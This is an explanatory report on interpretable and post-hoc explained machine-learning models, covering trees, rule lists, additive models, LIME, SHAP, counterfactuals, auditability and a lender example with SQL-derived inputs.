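# Readable models and explained black boxes: can a predictor stay auditable when its inputs come from external queries?

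## What do "readable by design" and "explained afterwards" mean?

A predictor is a program that maps facts about a case to a predicted outcome or a score. Lenders use predictors to estimate who will repay, hospitals to estimate which patients will return within a month, and courts to estimate who will be arrested again after release. Each input to a predictor, such as a patient's age or the number of payments a borrower missed in the past year, is called a feature. A person can write a predictor by hand, but most modern ones are built with machine learning, in which a training algorithm fits the program to past cases with known outcomes.

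A developer who wants people to understand a predictor has two broad options. One is to make it readable by design, so that a person can follow its actual decision logic. The other is to build whatever predicts well and then use a separate method to explain its outputs, which is called post-hoc explanation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sorts the field's techniques roughly this way but warns that the division is not absolute. Its later magazine version gives a practical reason to want either approach. A rejected loan applicant may want the reasoning in order to make a stronger application next time, or to contest a flawed premise and overturn the decision.

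Suppose a lender refuses any applicant who has two or more missed payments in the past 12 months (*m* ≥ 2) or an outside credit score below 600 (*s* < 600). That one-line rule is the whole predictor, so an applicant with one missed payment and a score of 583 can work out unaided that the lender will refuse them, and that 17 more points would reverse the decision.

### Black boxes and faithful explanations

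Suppose the lender replaces that line with a neural network that has millions of parameters. The network is a black box, a term that Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that a company keeps proprietary. Even a simple model can therefore be a black box if it is secret. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models by logistic regression, a fairly simple method that weights features and adds them up, and cites interpretability as a reason. But a lender that receives only the final score cannot see how it was calculated. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that opacity also depends on the audience, since a model may be opaque to its developers, to experts in the subject,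 or only to lay users.

An "explanation" of a black box usually means a second, simpler model meant to replicate most of its behaviour. Other forms include a written justification, a picture marking the parts of an image that most affect the output, and a list of similar past cases. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the predictor actually computes, which is a stricter test than giving the same answers. Suppose the lender's network uses income and never receives a postcode, but incomes in the region differ sharply by postcode. A second model could reproduce nearly all the refusals from postcodes alone, yet it would misdescribe how the network works. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on readable models instead of explained black boxes, partly because a readable model doesn't need a separate explanation that might misdescribe it.

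Much of the literature calls models that are readable by design "interpretable" and those explained afterwards "explainable", but usage is inconsistent. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) tabulates definitions from thirteen publications, some of which treat the two words as synonyms. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why, meaning what the output signifies for its user. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its connection to scientific knowledge. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in *Objectives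 and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) and adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term. This report follows Rudin in using "interpretable" to mean readable by design and "explainable" to mean explained afterwards.

### Three senses of transparency

That still leaves open what, exactly, a person can read. Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency:

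- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, in the way that one branch of a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) might stand for patients with high blood pressure.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training. People understand the training algorithm well enough to prove things about it, for example that it will settle on a single solution.

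A predictor can pass one of these tests and fail another. Linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, do well on algorithmic transparency, but nobody can hold one with several hundred features in mind. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with child welfare screeners whose tool was a linear model with more than 400 features that produced a risk score from 1 to 20. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features, even though people had selected them by hand and put them in ordinary language. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Weights can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

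Deep neural networks often take raw or lightly processed inputs that each make sense on their own, but nobody can step through the calculations or guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. A decision tree may have thousands of branches while any single case passes through a dozen, so a person could follow one decision without understanding the whole model. For reasons like this, Lipton denies that linear models, rule systems or trees are interpretable just because of their type. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) therefore limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

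Unlike Lipton, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three senses as nested, so a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The two definitions differ on a rule such as "refuse if V17 exceeds 0.4", where V17 is an anonymous column in a dataset. Anyone can apply the rule in a second, even though nobody can say what it means. Lipton's definition counts it as simulatable but not decomposable, while the nested definition counts it as neither. Lipton's version seems more useful for predictors that get their inputs from elsewhere, because it lets us judge the logic and the inputs separately.

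"Readable by design" is closest to simulatability. A model can be readable by design even if no one understands how it was trained. The lender's one-line rule would be just as easy to read if an inscrutable search procedure had found it.

### Readable versus auditable

A decision is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct it, reproduce it and check it against a stated standard. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define auditability as a system's capacity to be evaluated systematically and independently against predefined standards, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. They list documentation, traceable data and access to logs among the conditions for auditability. They also regard transparency and explainability as important contributors, so auditability is not entirely separate from them.

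The distinction is still clear enough to matter. If the lender publishes its rule on its website but keeps no copy of the inputs, people can read the rule but can't check a refusal from last March. A competitor might use a neural network but store its exact parameters and every applicant's inputs, and have a written policy that only the version its risk committee approved may decide applications. An auditor who doesn't understand the network could still rerun the competitor's decisions and check whether it followed the policy.

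Auditability depends heavily on the stated standard. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the obtainable records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The paper is about agents, language models that work in steps and operate external software, but the definition carries over easily to predictors. "We lend fairly" fails because it doesn't specify these elements. "Every refusal in March 2026 followed version 3 of our rule" could pass if the lender also names its own decision log and the credit agency's log of scores sent as the evidence, and accepts that one unsupported refusal would contradict the claim. The record writers must be named because a record's credibility depends on who wrote it and who could have altered it.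 Even a well-formed claim may be impossible to decide. In a teaching example from the paper, a firm loses an hour of server logs in a storage migration, and the auditor can no longer tell whether anyone had authorised a particular email.

The outsider can be a specific group rather than the general public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), also discussing agents, requires that "authorised parties" be able to reconstruct and verify what happened.

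### Where the lender's inputs come from

The lender keeps its ledger in a relational database, which stores facts in tables. Each row describes one thing or event, and each column holds one kind of value. A primary key is a column that identifies every row uniquely, such as a loan number. A foreign key is a column that holds another table's primary key and so links the two tables: every row in the table of instalments carries the number of the loan it belongs to. SQL is the standard language for queries, which are requests with a defined meaning that return data. For customer 4471, who applies on 1 March 2026, the query for missed payments might be:

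```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM loans
JOIN instalments ON instalments.loan_id = loans.loan_id
WHERE loans.customer_id = 4471
  AND instalments.due_on >= '2025-03-01'
  AND instalments.due_on <  '2026-03-01'
  AND instalments.paid_on IS NULL;
```

The database matches loans to their instalments and counts this customer's instalments that fell due in the 12 months before the application and have no payment date. For the credit score, the lender sends the applicant's name, birth date and address to a credit agency and gets back a number. Both are external queries, meaning requests to a source outside the predictor at the moment of prediction, but the lender controls only the database.

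Suppose the ledger returns 2, the agency returns 640, and the lender refuses. An auditor may need to check the rule, the query, the returned data and the choice of query, and any one of them can be wrong even if the other three are right.

The rule is the easy part. Two missed payments meet the condition *m* ≥ 2, so the refusal follows.

The query defines what "missed" means. This one counts only instalments that the customer has not paid at all, so it ignores an instalment paid three weeks late. If the lender's written policy counts any payment more than ten days late as missed, the SQL is wrong even though the rule is right. The same question of meaning applies to the agency's score, but the lender may have no way of finding out what it measures.

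The returned data can also be wrong. A clerk may have credited a payment to the wrong loan, or the agency may have matched the application to another person with the same name. If the agency has no file on the applicant, the lender's software might fill the gap with a zero, which the rule would treat as a very bad score. Zytek and colleagues found a similar problem in satellite monitoring, where experts needed a display to mark which values the software had filled in. Data can also change later. If customer 4471 pays off both instalments in April, an auditor who runs the identical query in June will get 0, and a correct refusal will look like a mistake. People who build predictors have a related requirement called point-in-time correctness. As Huang, Tichelman and colleagues (2026) state it in *RelAgent*, a feature may draw only on records dated before the moment of prediction. The query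 above restricts the due dates, but its result still reflects April's payments because the table does not record what it held on 1 March.

Finally, someone or something has to choose the queries, including whether they cover 12 months or 24 and which agency they go to. The lender's staff made these choices once, for all applicants, and an auditor can ask them why. In other systems, software chooses. Huang and colleagues have a language model search for useful SQL queries before deployment and then freeze them. *Query, Don't Train* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write new queries for every patient whose hospital readmission it predicts. In the paper's sample run, the model looked for past patients with the same values on five measurements, found none, and then searched for patients with similar values. Anyone who knows SQL can read these queries,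 but they don't show why the model loosened the search as it did, or whether loosening it differently would have changed the prediction. The model's written reasoning gives an explanation, which may or may not be faithful.

Stoisser and colleagues hold that even a language model's predictions stay interpretable when its queries are visible, and Huang and colleagues make the same claim for a conventional model fed by fixed SQL queries. The argument against both claims starts from Zytek and colleagues' observation that models are only as interpretable as their features. By that standard, the lender's rule would be no more readable than a score that only the agency can break down.

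## How do trees, rule lists and additive models show their logic, and when do they stop being readable?

The lender's one-line rule is short enough to write by hand. Machine learning produces similar rules, and much longer ones, mostly as decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems or additive models. In principle, a person can trace a prediction from inputs to output in any of these forms, but in practice the model has to be small enough to follow. Even a correct trace can suggest the wrong reason for a decision.

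In these examples, A stands for "two or more missed payments" and B for "a credit score below 600". The lender's rule is "refuse if A or B".

### Decision trees

A person reads a decision tree by answering questions from the top. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree for the lender's rule could test A first. If A is true, the applicant reaches a leaf marked "refuse". If A is false, the tree tests B, which leads to "refuse" if true and "accept" if false.

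A tree with enough leaves can memorise its training data, so developers who want a readable tree penalise size. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, give the usual training objective, which is to find the tree with the lowest value of

cost = (share of training cases the tree gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of leaves)

The developer chooses *λ*, the penalty for each leaf. Suppose the lender has 1,000 past loans and sets *λ* to 0.01. A tree with three leaves that gets 120 loans wrong has a score of 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15, where lower is better. A fourth leaf adds 0.01, so it is worth adding only if it corrects more than ten of those errors.

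Some evidence supports judging a tree's readability by its number of leaves. Babbar and colleagues cite one study in which people better understood trees with fewer leaves, and another in which people rated such trees as more interpretable. In the second study, people also preferred deep trees to shallow ones with the same number of leaves, perhaps because a deep tree with few leaves resembles a list of exceptions.

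### Greedy and optimal search

Traditional algorithms for building trees, such as CART and C4.5, are greedy. They pick the question that best separates the outcomes at that step, split the data by the answer and repeat this on each part, without revisiting earlier choices. One common measure of separation is entropy, *H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of cases with a given outcome, such as default. Entropy is highest when half of the loans default and zero when all or none do. With this measure, the algorithm picks the question that leaves the lowest average entropy in the two parts, weighted by their size.

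This method can miss questions that predict the outcome only in combination. Suppose seasonal workers default on monthly instalments, salaried workers default on seasonal instalments, and everyone else repays. If all four combinations are equally common, splitting the loans by type of work or by type of instalment leaves a 50% default rate in both groups, so neither question reduces entropy. A greedy algorithm may therefore split on an irrelevant question or stop, even though a tree with four leaves would classify every loan correctly.

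Optimal methods look for the tree with the lowest total cost. The number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth, so an algorithm can't try them all. GOSDT, short for "generalized and scalable optimal sparse decision trees", uses branch and bound. For each group of loans that a series of questions could produce, the algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the cost of handling that group. The upper bound starts at the cost of making the group a single leaf. Splitting the group produces at least two leaves, so it must cost at least 2*λ*. The bounds tighten as the search goes on. If the best tree found so far costs 0.15, and the algorithm can show that every tree starting with a question about income costs at least 0.17, it discards all of those trees without building them. It also saves its results for each group, because different series of questions often lead to the same one.

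Optimal trees are usually only modestly more accurate than greedy ones. Babbar and colleagues cite two comparisons in which the average gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, although one found gaps as large as 10 points on some datasets. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) reports that optimal trees are on average smaller and more accurate, provided that developers tune settings such as the size limit. In its experiments, the advantage did not disappear with more data and optimal trees were not more prone to overfitting, contrary to two common suspicions.

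"Optimal" here means only the lowest objective value on the training data for a given *λ*, depth limit and set of candidate questions. Many of these algorithms accept only yes-or-no features, so the lender must first turn the credit score into questions such as "below 600?" and "below 620?". If the best cut-off would have been 607 but it wasn't among the candidates, the search won't find it.

Exact methods are also limited by speed, especially with hundreds of features or deep trees. Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices hurt performance most near the top of a tree and very little near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly over the first few levels while assuming greedy choices below them, then replaces the greedy subtrees with optimal ones. It runs more than 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods, with a negligible loss in performance. More recent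 work includes exact formulations (*An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees*, 2026), approximate search for deep trees (*A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, 2026) and "anytime" search, which gives a usable tree whenever the user stops it (*Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, 2026).

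A language model can also propose a tree's tests. *From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) prompts one for simple tests such as "age ≥ 20", each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. A conventional procedure then arranges the tests into a tree using a handful of labelled examples. The language model reviews each path and can overwrite the prediction at its leaf if its confidence is high enough. The finished tree runs without the language model and anyone can read it, but the tree by itself doesn't show which leaf predictions come from the data and which come from the language model.

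### Rule lists and scoring systems

A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in a fixed order. The lender's version would be:

1. If A, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if B, refuse.
3. Otherwise, accept.

A person reads down a rule list and stops at the first rule that applies. CORELS, the best-known method for finding optimal rule lists, uses branch and bound much as GOSDT does, but penalizes each rule instead of each leaf.

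Long rule lists are harder to read than they look because their rules are ordered. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, points out that each rule's meaning depends on all the earlier rules having failed. If the tenth rule is "otherwise, if income is above 40,000, accept", it covers only people who matched none of the first nine rules, and a reader has to work out who they are. RuleFit, an older method, avoids this problem by using unordered rules, which it collects from many trees and gives positive or negative weights. But according to Krishnamoorthy, 10 to 20 of these rules may apply to the same case, often sharing variables and pushing the prediction in opposite directions.

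A scoring system gives points for each condition and compares the total with a threshold. The lender could give 2 points each for A and B and refuse anyone with 2 or more. Training minimises errors plus a penalty for each condition that earns points, and it restricts the points to small whole numbers so that a nurse or a loan officer can add them up on the spot.

Because a scoring system only adds points, it cannot single out the borrowers whose instalments don't match their income. It would have to refuse both a seasonal worker on monthly instalments and a salaried worker on seasonal instalments. But if the points for "seasonal worker" and "seasonal instalments" are each enough for a refusal, a seasonal worker on seasonal instalments gets both sets of points and is refused too, even though they would repay. A tree or a rule list handles this case easily because it can test two conditions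 together.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model also adds up contributions, but each contribution can follow a curve instead of being a fixed number of points:

*F* = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here *β*₀ is a constant baseline and each function *f* converts one feature into a positive or negative contribution. When the outcome is yes or no, the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*F*)) turns the total *F* into a probability. Training chooses the functions that assign high probability to the outcomes in the past data.

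Suppose the lender's baseline is −2.0. One missed payment contributes 0.5, and a credit score of 583 contributes 1.2. The total is −0.3, which gives a default probability of about 43%. To explain the prediction, the lender can show the applicant the model's actual calculation as two graphs, one per feature, with the applicant's place marked on each.

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a widely used modern additive model. Its training algorithm builds each feature's curve from many small corrections, so the finished curve is a staircase with a separate value for each narrow range, or bin, of the feature. The model also includes terms for selected pairs of features, one of which could capture the mismatch between work and instalments. The software finds pairs automatically, but users have to specify any term for three or more features. Krishnamoorthy gives the example of a breast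 cancer model in which the size, outline and texture of cell nuclei matter jointly.

### When a model becomes too big to read

All of these forms are readable when small. Krishnamoorthy measures how quickly that changes by counting "inspection units", the conditions a reviewer has to read, either across the whole model or only for a single prediction. On a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features, an EBM had 12,593 units. On a seizure-detection dataset with 178 features, it had 145,155, almost three times as many as a random forest, a standard black box made of many deep trees.

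The table gives some of Krishnamoorthy's results. XGBoost is a popular black box that adds up the outputs of many trees, and RPTE is Krishnamoorthy's method.

| Model | Whole model, breast cancer data | Whole model, mean of 12 datasets | Single prediction, mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 12,593 | 13,597 | 28.7 |
| XGBoost | 1,478 | 1,773 | 279.2 |
| RuleFit | 63 | 78 | 78.1 |
| RPTE | 46 | 72 | 30.0 |

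An EBM looks far less readable than a black box by the first two columns, but it is the most readable of the four by the last. An applicant who wants to understand one refusal needs only the contributions that applied to them, but a regulator checking that the model never does anything strange has to examine every bin. Even then, the count probably exaggerates the difficulty, because a person can take in a smooth curve with 200 bins at a glance. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the units count conditions but don't measure how hard each one is to understand. The seizure dataset also inflates the mean for EBMs, whose median across the 12 datasets is 514.

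RPTE is designed to keep the whole model small by barring each tree from using a variable that an earlier tree has used. It first builds a limited set of features, including some combinations of the original variables, and grows a series of small trees from them. It then discards the trees' provisional outputs and fits the weights of all the leaves together, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. A prediction is the sum of one leaf weight from each tree, plus weights for some features outside the trees. An ordinary ensemble might split on cholesterol in 30 trees at 15 different thresholds, whereas a reader of an RPTE model can find every split on cholesterol in a single tree. The terms outside the trees can still reuse variables unless the developer turns on a stricter setting, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

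A rule with fewer conditions is not necessarily easier to understand. One RPTE rule for heart disease requires, among other things, that a patient's cholesterol multiplied by the numerical code for a heart test result be no more than 628.5. This condition is easy to check with a calculator but hard to interpret medically. In Lipton's terms, the rule is simulatable but not decomposable.

A model can also have so many rules that even specialists want a summary. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that predicts the risk of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. An algorithm extracted the model's 301 rules from a group of neural networks. Several rules can apply to one patient, each with its own numerical conditions. Umbrico and colleagues argue that although AI experts regard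 such rules as explainable, doctors and patients may not fully understand them.

The solution adapts a search-engine formula that measures how characteristic a word is of a document. It treats each rule as a document and each risk factor as a word, but reverses the usual scoring so that factors found in many of the patient's rules rank highest. This produces a short list of factors with percentages. The list is a post-hoc explanation of a supposedly readable model, and it can misdescribe that model just as an explanation of a black box can. A factor that appears in every applicable rule automatically gets the top score, even if its thresholds are so loose that it hardly affects the prediction.

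### When a tree's path gives the wrong reason

Even a tiny tree can mislead. In the tree that tests A and then B, an applicant with one missed payment and a credit score of 583 gets the path "fewer than two missed payments, and a score below 600, so refuse". Every step is accurate, but the score alone settles the case. Someone who takes the path as the explanation might conclude that the applicant's fairly good payment record mattered, or even counted against them. Testing the score first would shift the problem to applicants refused for missed payments, whose paths would then include "a score of 600 or more".

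Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that a path in a decision tree can contain arbitrarily many irrelevant conditions. One example is the rule "refuse if any of *n* conditions is true". Whatever order a tree tests the conditions in, someone who meets only the last one follows a path with *n* conditions, of which *n* − 1 are irrelevant to the refusal. Every tree that represents the rule correctly has such a path, so no training algorithm can avoid this.

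They then measured how common redundant conditions are, using 67 public datasets and two programs for building trees. In trees from Interpretable AI, a commercial tool designed for readability, an average of 32.1% of paths contained at least one redundant condition. In trees from ITI, an older program, the average was 46.9%. Optimal trees also have this problem. In four published examples built with GOSDT or its predecessor OSDT, between 55% and 75% of paths had redundant conditions, though four trees are too few to establish a typical rate. Deep trees gave the most extreme results. One path in a tree for thyroid disease had 40 conditions when five or six were enough.

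Removing the redundancy is easy. The simplest of their algorithms drops one condition at a time from a path and restores it if the remaining conditions could lead to a leaf with a different prediction. For the applicant above, the algorithm first drops "fewer than two missed payments". Every route through the tree with a score below 600 still ends in "refuse", so the condition stays out. The algorithm then drops "a score below 600", but restores it because an applicant could now reach "accept". The explanation becomes "refused because the score is below 600". Cleaning up a whole tree took an average of 0.06 seconds for Interpretable AI's trees and 0.29 seconds for ITI's. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), by the same researchers, describes an earlier version of the method.

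Decision trees are interpretable enough for most purposes, although Izza and colleagues conclude that they shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. A path with redundant tests still shows the tests in the order the tree makes them, so an auditor can follow it to reproduce a decision. Their finding matters when someone needs the reason for a decision. For example, a lender that must tell an applicant why it refused them should send the shortened explanation instead of the full path.

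The order of a tree's questions can also mislead. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) points out that two trees can make identical predictions for everyone while testing the features in a different order. Training algorithms usually choose between such trees arbitrarily, yet a common way of ranking features by importance will give different rankings for each. On data about rearrest after prison, a search for near-optimal trees returned about 12,800 on average, but these made only about 2,100 distinct sets of predictions.

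Order matters even more when an input is missing. Suppose the lender's ledger is offline but the credit agency has returned a score of 583. A tree that checks missed payments first can't make a prediction, although the lender would refuse the applicant whatever the ledger contained. McTavish and colleagues avoid this by converting the tree into an unordered list of sufficient conditions. For the lender these are "refuse if A", "refuse if B", and "accept if neither". They prove that the converted version gives an answer exactly when every possible value of the missing inputs would lead to the same prediction. The lender can also gather inputs in the cheapest order. If the agency charges for each score, the lender can check its own ledger first and skip the fee whenever it finds two missed payments.

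The conversion can be slow for large trees, because finding the shortest list of conditions is a hard computational problem. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows that checking whether two trees are equivalent is much easier. The test compares every path in one tree with every path in the other, and the trees are equivalent if no case could follow two paths that end in different predictions. An auditor could use this test to confirm that a redrawn tree decides every case as the old one did.

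### Do people understand readable models better?

The best evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a linear model, which is closer to a scoring system than to a tree. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two-feature and eight-feature versions made the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

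In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then took a test with twelve more. For each test apartment, those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally gave their own price estimate. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions more accurately than everyone else (*p* < 0.001). But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Following the model more closely could have helped participants, because its estimates were more accurate on average than their own.

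The last two test apartments were chosen to see whether participants would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who couldn't (*p* = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

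In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they learned anything about the model. This time, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how well they corrected the errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, half of whom saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the weights did worse again without the warning, but the difference was not significant with it.

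These results undermine the idea that a readable model automatically lets its users catch mistakes, but they don't show that readability is useless for finding errors. The researchers could design the traps because they read the model and saw that it overvalued bathrooms. An auditor with time to study a model is in a similar position, unlike someone who has to make a quick series of estimates. The participants were members of the public paid $1 to $2.50 to work online, and the results may not carry over to experts or to trees and rule lists.

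Newer evidence is more limited. Umbrico and colleagues asked 30 people, including AI experts and people from other fields, to rate three presentations of the 301-rule model's output for four realistic patients. Participants found the raw rules significantly less interpretable and less useful than either a chart or a list of the main factors, and the experts' ratings didn't differ significantly from the others'. The study measured only opinions, which is a weakness because opinions don't always match behavior. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, participants reported more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, yet followed its predictions no more closely.

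## How do explanations of black-box models work, and how far can they be trusted?

If the lender replaces its rule with a neural network, nobody can trace a refusal through the network as they could through a small tree. Most post-hoc methods instead run the network on altered versions of the application and record how the output changes. They don't need access to the network's internals, so they work on almost any predictor. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are popular examples. All three are local, meaning they explain one prediction at a time.

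### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates the black box near a single case with a much simpler model, known as a local surrogate. To explain a refusal, the software does the following:

1. It makes many altered copies of the application by adding random noise to the features.
2. It runs the black box on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real application.
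4. It fits a linear model to the black box's outputs, counting errors on heavily weighted copies the most.

As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, the software looks for the surrogate *g* with the lowest value of

Σ *π*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + *Ω*(*g*)

The sum runs over the altered copies *z*. Here *f*(*z*) is the black box's output, *π*(*z*) is the copy's weight, and *Ω*(*g*) is a penalty for each feature the surrogate uses. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. A large negative coefficient on credit score would mean that, for applicants like this one, a higher score lowers the predicted risk.

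LIME sets the weights by a rule of thumb, and the choice can change the explanation completely. Suppose the network has learned the lender's old rule, and the applicant has one missed payment and a score of 583. If only copies within ten points of 583 count, the network refuses all of them, and LIME gives the credit score a coefficient of zero even though the score alone caused the refusal. A wider neighbourhood would include scores above 600, and the score's effect would appear.

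### SHAP and the Shapley formula

Changing one feature at a time can make important features look irrelevant. An applicant with two missed payments and a score of 583 would still be refused if only one of these problems were fixed, so neither seems to matter. SHAP avoids this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to their contributions. Here, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

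Let *v*(*S*) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known. The credit for feature *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, |*S*| is the number in *S*, and the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when the features are revealed in random order. The second is the change in expected output when *i* is revealed after the features in *S*. The credit is therefore the average change from revealing feature *i* over all orders.

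A model can't run with inputs missing, so the software has to fill them in. The interventional version of SHAP draws the missing values from the whole population, ignoring the known features. The conditional version draws them from cases that match the known features.

A small example shows how much this matters. A model outputs *x*₁ and never reads *x*₂, but in the data *x*₂ is always an exact copy of *x*₁. Each is 1 half the time. For a case with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, the expected outputs are:

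| Known features | Interventional *v* | Conditional *v* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. Given *x*₂ = 1, the conditional version sets *x*₁ to 1, whereas the interventional version still treats *x*₁ as equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two features can be revealed in either order. In the interventional version, revealing *x*₁ raises the expected output by 0.5 in both orders, so *x*₁ gets a credit of 0.5 and *x*₂ gets 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature is revealed first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25, and *x*₂ gets half of the credit even though the model never uses it.

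*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes this as a tension between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". The interventional version runs the model on cases that can't exist, although it seems the obvious choice for an auditor who wants to know which inputs a program uses. Suppose another model gives the same outputs on real cases, but outputs *a* when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, and *b* when *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1. The interventional credit for *x*₁ works out to (1 + *a* − *b*) / 4. A model that reads only *x*₂ has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so *x*₁ gets nothing and *x*₂ gets 0.5. The two models therefore get opposite explanations even though they agree on every case that will ever occur.

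SHAP also takes a lot of computation, because *n* features form 2ⁿ sets. In practice, software samples some of the sets or orders. Kernel SHAP, the usual method, fits a weighted linear model somewhat as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate the Shapley values. It uses the interventional version by default.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would reverse the decision, such as "with a credit score of 600, the lender would have accepted you". The software looks for the smallest change *u* to the inputs *x* such that the black box gives a different decision for *x* + *u* than for *x*. Which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured, so somebody has to decide how many points of credit score count as much as one missed payment.

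*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes strong counterfactuals, which are the nearest cases with a different decision, from weak ones, which need only have a different decision. Practical programs search by rules of thumb and can't guarantee finding the nearest case, so applicants usually get a weak counterfactual.

Anyone who can run the black box can check a counterfactual by running it on the changed case, but the change may be impossible to make in reality. In the copied-input example, the smallest change sets *x*₁ to 0 and leaves *x*₂ at 1, even though one input is a copy of the other.

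### Rudin's argument

Rudin's main argument against explaining black boxes has five steps:

1. An explanation is a second, simpler model that replicates most of the black box's behaviour.
2. If the second model were completely faithful, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the black box.
3. An explanation that falls short of this must therefore misrepresent the black box for some cases.
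4. Users who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation for any particular case.
5. If they can't trust the explanation, they can't trust the black box either.

Rudin's example for the fourth step is an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, which means a tenth of the explanations are wrong.

The second step is nearly true by definition. Suppose researchers discovered that the lender's network gives exactly the same answers as "refuse if A or B". That explanation would be simple and correct for every input, but Rudin would then count the network as interpretable. Afroogh and colleagues similarly treat any post-hoc explanation in their glossary as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

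The first step is easier to challenge, because many explanations aren't meant to replicate the black box. "With a score of 600, the lender would have accepted you" describes only one other case. It leaves out almost everything about the network but can still be perfectly accurate about that case. It may also be all an applicant needs for recourse, meaning a way to get a different decision next time.

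Developers can use even inaccurate explanations for debugging, because they can investigate each lead and lose only a little time if it is false. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a column with unexpectedly high importance, which may mean that the outcome has leaked into the inputs. Afroogh and colleagues also accept that explanation tools help with debugging, but they criticize using explanations to win users' trust.

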